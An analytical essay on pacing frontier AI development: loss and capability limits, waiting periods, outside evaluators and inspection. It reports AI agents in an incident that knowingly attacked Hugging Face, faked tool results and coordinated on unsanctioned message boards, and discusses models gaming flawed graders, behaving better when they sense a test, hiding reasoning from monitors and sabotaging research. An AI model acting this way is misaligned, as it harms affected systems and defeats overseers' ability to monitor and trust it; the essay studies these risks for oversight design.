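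Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. In its usual form, a model of ability C has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and 77% when a is 0.1 and C is 12 points above D. The calculation finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method still works when many models have no score on many of the benchmarks.

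This scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 149 is not 9% more capable than one that scores 137, though it should do better on most benchmarks. Here are four of OpenAI's models, with an illustrative loss limit of 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
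| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows two models that score higher. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would do the same. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

One defence of the loss limit is that GPT-4.5 might have beaten o1 and o3 if it had received the reasoning training they had. A cautious regulator could therefore have good reason to stop the strongest base model before anyone built on it. But a loss limit would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, so nearly all of that progress came after pretraining.

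Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster, but the index did not speed up to the same degree. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. A very low loss is therefore a useful warning that a model is probably very capable. But people need a limit to assure them that a permitted model is not too capable, and loss cannot do that by itself.

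### Scoring badly on purpose

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to score badly. Kaplan's second objection is that doing so would cost them almost nothing. Customers pay for the finished assistant, so a company could let its pretraining loss look worse than necessary without losing sales.

One way involves the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments training makes to a model's weights. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle and lowers the loss. A company could change this step, report the higher loss, and recover the difference during reinforcement learning. It could also add other goals to pretraining, or use a method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once and does not need to predict the next token. Even testing on text in an unfamiliar format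 would raise the loss. A company could do any of these without intending to cheat, because a limit would give it less reason to choose the methods that lower the loss most.

An inspector with access to the training process could close some of these gaps by testing the model at several points, including after reinforcement learning, or by running a standard final stage of pretraining on a copy. But such rules would grow longer with each new training method, and a model that doesn't predict the next token may have no comparable loss.

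Kaplan thinks an overall capability score would be harder to lower, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result, and auditors would be more likely to notice a lie. That is probably true for released products, but it is less clear for a model the company uses only internally, because no customer can compare the reported score with the model's actual work.

Loss also has an advantage over Kaplan's alternatives. A fully trained model may recognise a test and behave differently, but this is much less likely to affect the loss of a raw pretrained model, because that loss is calculated directly from the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text.

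### Which stage of training is more dangerous?

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much harder in the second stage, or move some next-token prediction into that stage and call it something else.

Getting around a limit this way would take a lot of compute. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. OpenAI nevertheless gained 22 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change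 in pretraining loss, so the inefficiency would not stop companies from doing this.

Kaplan argues that the result would also be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or sets of automatically graded tasks. If the grading is flawed, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to pursue scores in general. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

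Anthropic also compared four models that went through similar later training, using an automated audit in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, scored 2.67. This fits Kaplan's view that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be undergoing a test, so it may have behaved better only during the audit.

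OpenAI is most worried about pretraining, because a stronger pretrained model can do more without writing its reasoning down, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. OpenAI found that models could complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan accepts much of OpenAI's concern but replies that better pretraining would also improve the models used as monitors. He judges that it would be riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped.

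The available data cannot settle this. A stronger monitor helps only if it still has something to read, and Anthropic's audit scores don't measure hidden reasoning. But Kaplan's objection applies to a limit that covers only pretraining, and Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". If those measurements included one of the finished model, companies would gain much less by moving their effort to the second stage of training.

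### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

**Overall capability** would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whereas loss did not. But it can be measured only after the company has the model, when staff may already be using it. This matters because the strongest models are internal. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and the unreleased November model scores 186.3, so a limit that applied only to released models would miss the one most useful for building a successor.

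Anthropic's index would also be an awkward standard for its rivals, because Anthropic chose the benchmarks and most of them are private. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their publicly available configuration, which may account for part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. A shared index would need common benchmarks and test conditions, and someone would have to keep adding harder tasks as models solved the old ones.

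The ability to **evade monitoring** is a more direct measure of the danger. Two equally capable models may differ greatly in how well they can hide what they are doing, and only the one that hides better needs to be stopped. But this ability is hard to measure reliably, because a model that can deceive a monitor may also be able to fail a test of deception deliberately. A low score could therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that it is very good at hiding.

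**The speed-up of AI research** is the measure most directly tied to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. These facts are useful, though the share of work AI does doesn't measure how much faster research has become. A company can count the lines of code its models write, but to measure the speed-up it has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI.

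Outside tests of research ability are also becoming less reliable. METR researchers report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They estimate that the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long an expert would need, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test built around day-long tasks would need tasks lasting more than a week within a year, and creating those tasks and timing experts on them is slow.

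### What would count as passing?

The second half of Pachocki's proposal is a milestone that would let companies cross a limit. Neither he nor Kaplan has set a passing standard for monitorability. Without one, a strict limit would become a halt with no agreed end, and a company that wanted to continue could declare its monitoring good enough.

A pass mark would need to specify what the monitor must catch, how often, and with how many false alarms. For example, evaluators could instruct a model to secretly sabotage its results on 300 ordinary research tasks, and mix these with honest runs. The rule might require the monitor to catch every sabotage attempt and flag no more than one honest run in a thousand. A monitor that misses 1% of such attempts would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300), so if it caught them all, the evaluators could be about 95% confident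 that it misses fewer than 1%.

Even this demanding standard would leave some risk. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and 100 of them involve sabotage. A monitor that misses 1% of the sabotage would let one of those runs through every day, and it would wrongly flag about 1,000 others for staff to review. The confidence figure holds only for sabotage like that in the test, and a more capable model might find methods the evaluators had not thought of.

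A second condition could cover hidden reasoning. Evaluators would prevent the model from writing a chain of thought and test which harmful tasks it could still complete. The model would fail if it could plan any of a listed set of attacks this way. This condition would probably become harder to meet as loss fell, given OpenAI's finding about tasks completed without a chain of thought. If models came to fail every time, companies would need a monitoring method that does not rely on written reasoning, such as reading a model's plans from its internal activity. Pachocki seems to anticipate this need, since one of his milestones is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

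There may be little time to write such a test. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, and Pachocki expects new abilities in a range whose upper end is 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

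## How much would waiting periods slow development?

A new model normally takes over research from its predecessor as soon as it is ready. A waiting period delays that handover, so each cycle of AI building AI takes longer. It also depends less on measuring ability than a limit on loss or capability does, because it mainly requires counting days.

Anthropic is trying a short waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work can use the new model immediately and that researchers can continue capabilities work with older models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called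 the wait an experiment that may grow longer. The policy came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he is looking for a line between using models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, which AI companies have done for years, and full recursive self-improvement. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

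### The cost of a single wait

A 14-day wait doesn't cost 14 days of progress, because the older model goes on helping. If the older model makes research *a* times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it *b* times as fast, then:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − a ÷ b)

Suppose the older model speeds research 2-fold and the new one would speed it 2.5-fold. The first figure is realistic, since The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second is invented. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would take 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 2.8 days. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, delays them by 15 days.

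The result changes a lot if the new model is a much larger step. The table keeps the older model at 2-fold.

| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost to a 14-day wait | Days lost to a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.8 | 15 |
| 4-fold | 7 | 37.5 |
| 10-fold | 11.2 | 60 |

A single waiting period can never delay development by more than its own length, and the delay comes close to that only if the old model is almost useless compared with the new one. This is attractive in a safety rule because the wait slows a company little while models improve gradually and a lot when a model makes a sudden jump, which is when people have the most reason to be careful.

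The slowdown may be smaller than the formula gives, because a company knows in advance when the wait will end. It can spend those two weeks on work that doesn't need the new model and start the rest on the fifteenth day.

### How the waits add up

In the earlier toy example, the first generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next table adds a waiting period, using a 360-day year.

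| Generation | Days with no wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| Third | 90 | 97 | 120 |
| Fourth | 45 | 52 | 75 |
| Fifth | 22.5 | 29.5 | 45 |
| Sixth | 11.3 | 18.3 | 30 |
| Total | 349 | 384 | 480 |

The 14-day wait delays each generation by seven days. That is 4% of the development time for the second generation but 62% for the sixth, so a fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. Over the five generations, the total delay is 35 days with the 14-day wait and 131 days with the 60-day wait. By the fifth generation, the 60-day wait is longer than the time it takes to develop a model, so researchers finish the next model before they are allowed to use the previous one.

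With a 14-day wait, the generations no longer all fit into less than two years. Researchers can use only models that are at least 14 days old, so the models that already exist limit how fast research can go for the next two weeks. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not accelerate out of control within days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to restrain the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is good in this narrow sense.

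### What the forecasting models say

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's modelling to estimate how far waiting periods would delay two milestones: AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model through to superintelligence.

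| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows with each later milestone because the company has sat through more waits by then. Gould and Bostock say it isn't larger because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, and the formula reflects the same reasoning. Häggström got a higher figure for the 14-day wait, 84 days, by multiplying it by six generations and deliberately assuming no progress during a wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be half that, 42 days.

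These estimates agree partly because they share a model, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which the post calls a generous assumption. A wait that applied only to major new models would slow development less. The figures are medians of wide distributions.

Even the generous estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote that it could greatly reduce the risk. In the simulation, each day of a 60-day wait causes about two days of delay. At that ratio, a year's delay would take a wait of almost six months. It would probably take more, since each day of a 14-day wait causes about 2.6 days of delay and the ratio seems to fall as waits get longer.

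A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research would take effect sooner than a waiting period, and Larsen and Dean estimate that it could gain about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo, two members of the group, rate such caps as about as good as waits or slightly better. They would ideally use both, the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its longer-term effect. The wait's delayed effect fits the toy example, where the 14-day wait hardly matters in the second generation.

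### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that, according to the group's modelling, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Staff can keep testing ideas with existing models during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

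Under the formula, losing 2.5 days out of 42 implies that the delayed model would speed up research by only about 6% more than the models already in use. That 6% may be too low. OpenAI's recent leap in mathematics followed a switch to a model with a lower pretraining loss. If Anthropic's next run would have lifted research speed from 2-fold to 4-fold, a six-week delay would set research back 21 days. The loss depends on how much of the next advance comes from the new run and how much from research that continues anyway.

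Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial". In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay halves its lead on the next model.

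Both claims can be right, because Amodei is measuring Anthropic's place in a race, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. A six-week wait loses Anthropic six weeks of sales, even if its engineers use the time to make up nearly all the lost progress. But if Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities only three days later than it otherwise would have, it has also lost only about three days in the race to build them. On Lifland's estimate, the six weeks would be a real commercial sacrifice and provide useful time for security work, but would barely slow development.

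The 14-day wait would probably slow development more than the one-time six-week delay, because it would recur with every model that advances the frontier, for as long as Anthropic kept it up. Lifland calls the 14-day trial "non-negligible" and would like a period longer than 90 days.

### What a wait is for besides delay

A company's staff are usually the first to rely on a new model, and a waiting period gives them time to test it first. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that nobody in the company use a new model for anything except safety testing for a minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period should grow, annawang argues, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in swarms of agents, over long tasks or once a model has built up memories.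 For example, an agent that works on one task for a week can finish only two in a row during a 14-day wait.

Anthropic's trial is looser because it bars the new model only from capabilities research, so staff could use it for other work on the first day. The wait also ends after a fixed time, whether or not testing is finished and whatever the results, though Anthropic has other rules on testing.

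A waiting period meant to allow time for testing must specify when the wait begins. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If the wait begins only when training ends, researchers could use that checkpoint in the meantime. annawang would therefore apply a separate wait to each checkpoint once any version of the model is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some index and a company improves its model three points at a time. The second improvement would put the model six points above the last one to complete its wait, so the rule would apply. It would never apply if each version were compared only with the one before.

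annawang considered a stricter rule that would also stop the company from training the next checkpoint during the wait, and rejected it for two reasons. Companies would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would hold up their work. Better algorithms would also pile up unused and then produce a larger jump when training resumed.

Anthropic's version of the waiting period also gives safety researchers a head start. During the wait, they can use the new model while capabilities researchers use the old one. If the new model speeds up research 2.5-fold and the old one 2-fold, the safety team gains 2.8 days over a 14-day wait, the same amount that the capabilities team loses. This helps only if the safety team has enough staff and chips to use the new model, and the advantage is small unless the new model is much better than the old one.

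The last purpose is to reduce the risk from the models themselves. A model that does AI research could sabotage it, or train its successor to share its goals instead of those its developers intended. The AI Futures Project gave this risk as one reason for its August proposal to allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The rule would delay the use of models capable of either for that work. After nine months, customers would also have used most of these models heavily and might have noticed faults that the developer missed, but fourteen days is too short for much of that.

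Older models are not always safer, though. In Anthropic's audit of four recent models, the strongest behaved best. If that preliminary pattern holds from one generation to the next, a long wait would leave research to models that are less able to do serious harm but somewhat more likely to misbehave.

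## Who would check that the limits are kept?

Only someone who can read a company's internal logs can tell whether its researchers used a new model during a 14-day waiting period. Checking a cap on compute requires counting chips, and checking a limit on loss requires testing the raw pretrained model. There are four main designs for outside oversight.

| Design | What the checkers see | When they see it | What they can stop | Limit it suits best |
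|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a finished model | How the model behaves on set tasks | After training, usually before release | The release, if a law lets them | A limit on measured capability |
| Audits of a company's processes | Documents, data and staff that the company makes available | At intervals, mostly after the work | Nothing directly | A cap on research's share of compute |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, staff and training in progress | Continuously | Nothing directly, but they can raise an alarm early | A waiting period or a limit on loss |
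| An international inspectorate | Chips, energy use and declared training runs | On regular and surprise visits | Whatever governments agree to | A cap on training compute |

### Testing the finished model

Outside testers already examine some models before release. METR published summaries of such evaluations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Testing exposes few company secrets because the testers mainly need access to the model. A second team can also repeat the tests to check the results.

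METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them, so a test done just before release can come too late. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would never have covered it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the model's hacking skills. Testers who examine only the customer version of a model can miss what the same model does inside the company.

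### Auditing the company's own account

An auditor usually starts from what the company has written about itself. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft of an internal team's review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence the company had used to decide that an earlier model had not passed a capability threshold. METR then asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its argument, a method that depends on the company answering honestly.

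Auditors can still disagree with the company in public. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its findings about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

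Access to private documents helps most when a company tells the public less than it knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but the difference matters because a doubling of the pace of AI progress triggers duties under Anthropic's policy.

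### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in after an incident. On 28 July 2026 METR published a list of questions that such an inquiry should answer, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI covering seven questions. Six resembled questions on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

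The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR's investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreement also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

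The repeat visits made a large difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR's team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board on which they coordinated. The team then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This let it check how complete OpenAI's data was without relying only on OpenAI's assurance.

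With this evidence, METR could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and that they knew the attack was outside their task. It also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked. It could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion had gone or whether the planned repairs would work, because the agreement excluded these questions. OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The company says agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

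The amount of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of even one million tokens each. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. Using another company's model might reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

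OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published findings. METR's private report had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

A more serious difficulty is that METR needs companies to invite it back. It wrote that it knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

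### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised embedded evaluators less than a month after METR published its findings, and called embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing. Evaluators already inside the company when an incident happens do not have to negotiate for entry or wait for the company to assemble a dataset. They could also check, on day nine of a waiting period, whether the company is observing it by looking at which model the capabilities researchers are using.

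Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

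Outside researchers on shorter visits had already found faults that would be very hard to find by reading a company's description of its monitoring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

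Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has long kept resident examiners at the largest ones. The comparison is accurate about access, since these examiners also read internal records and talk to staff while decisions are still under way. But bank examiners work for the government. A bank must by law show them its records and cannot remove them, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. The terms that Сизов describes give METR no comparable powers, and the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

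The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not independent enough for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority seems right, but the case on independence is more mixed, and it helps to consider money and choice separately.

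Anthropic's stated criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR does well by these criteria. It is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it, though it does use free model access from the companies it assesses. A firm that depends on clients' fees has a stronger reason to please them. Oversight can still work with industry money, since the Comptroller's office is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises. But those banks cannot choose another examiner if they dislike its findings, whereas Anthropic chose METR. A neutral body could remove this problem by assigning evaluators to companies and rotating them, which would also weaken social ties.

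The right to publish is stronger than Gyges could have known in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

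METR's next major assessment of Anthropic, however, had broader redaction terms. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on a question where experts with full access are unsure. Readers could trust that judgement more easily if a second evaluator saw the same evidence and reached a conclusion separately.

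Wider access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) lets only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's answers, and it refers to such models by code names. Embedding evaluators may be safer than sending material out, because they work on the company's own laptops, but it still adds six people whom a spy could bribe or deceive.

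Finding enough qualified people may be harder. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord took in a team of six, they would need 36 evaluators who understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company's own experts have missed. Most people with those skills can work for the companies instead. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would help with the shortage, since less experienced staff could run them once specialists had designed them. METR (2025) contributed to a common standard, AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

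Other companies have given outsiders temporary access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early-2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. But METR's public list of its work, which runs to 5 November, shows no standing team at any of Anthropic's rivals. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, but a company could do that without hosting a standing team.

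### What would inspectors count?

An embedded team sees only the company that has agreed to host it, so it cannot find a secret project elsewhere. That would be a job for the international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Nuclear inspectors mainly count material. They add what arrived at a site to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find there. Seals and cameras help them detect tampering between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to notice within about a month if that much unused material goes missing, because turning it into a weapon could take only weeks.

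The closest counterpart for AI would be an account of computing time. Suppose a company has a million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 30 days they provide 720 million chip-hours. If the company can use its logs to account for 700 million of them, the missing 20 million would be enough for nearly 3 × 10^25 operations, almost three times the threshold Anthropic recommends for regulation. An error of less than 3% could hide a large training run. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

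Inspectors could also work out how often to visit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so a check every six months should catch it in time. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient in a year, the cluster could produce an equally capable model in 29 days, and the six-monthly check would come too late. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed nearly this fast. AI inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount of computing they looked for, and search more and smaller sites.

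Counting material also works because nobody can copy plutonium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a stolen copy, although the thief would need chips to run it. Inspectors would also have to learn what the declared chips were doing, because a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a model. Embedded evaluators could find this out, so an inspectorate would probably need something like them at the largest sites.

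The IAEA cannot itself stop a nuclear weapons programme. It reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. OpenAI's proposed authority would have more formal power, since it could restrict how widely a developer deployed a system, but governments would have to grant it that power and enforce its decisions.

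They would also have to move much faster than they did with nuclear energy. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. Companies could begin voluntarily in the meantime, as OpenAI suggested. The log of chip use that Larsen and Dean propose would be a practical first step, because inspectors could not reconstruct those records years later.

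## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Inspectors can only check limits that companies or governments have accepted. Anthropic will not commit to pausing alone, because it fears that less careful developers would then set the pace. An agreement among rivals could solve that problem, but each company could gain by breaking it, and the agreement might be illegal in the United States.

### A two-company example

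Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. The points are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

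A promise to slow down doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty does. Suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability q, and the company then loses F points. Racing now costs qF on average. When the rival slows, a company gets 4 − qF by racing and 3 by slowing, so slowing is at least as good if

qF ≥ 1

When the rival races, the company compares 1 − qF with 0, which gives the same condition.

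With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 2 points, and with a 10% chance it must be at least 10. If a point is worth $1 billion, the $450 million that the fictional Halden Labs would pay for ignoring its whole waiting period is too little, even if the evaluator always catches the violation. The penalty must also increase with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 10 points instead of 4, because the first company to automate AI research might capture most of the market, the expected penalty, qF, would have to be at least 7.

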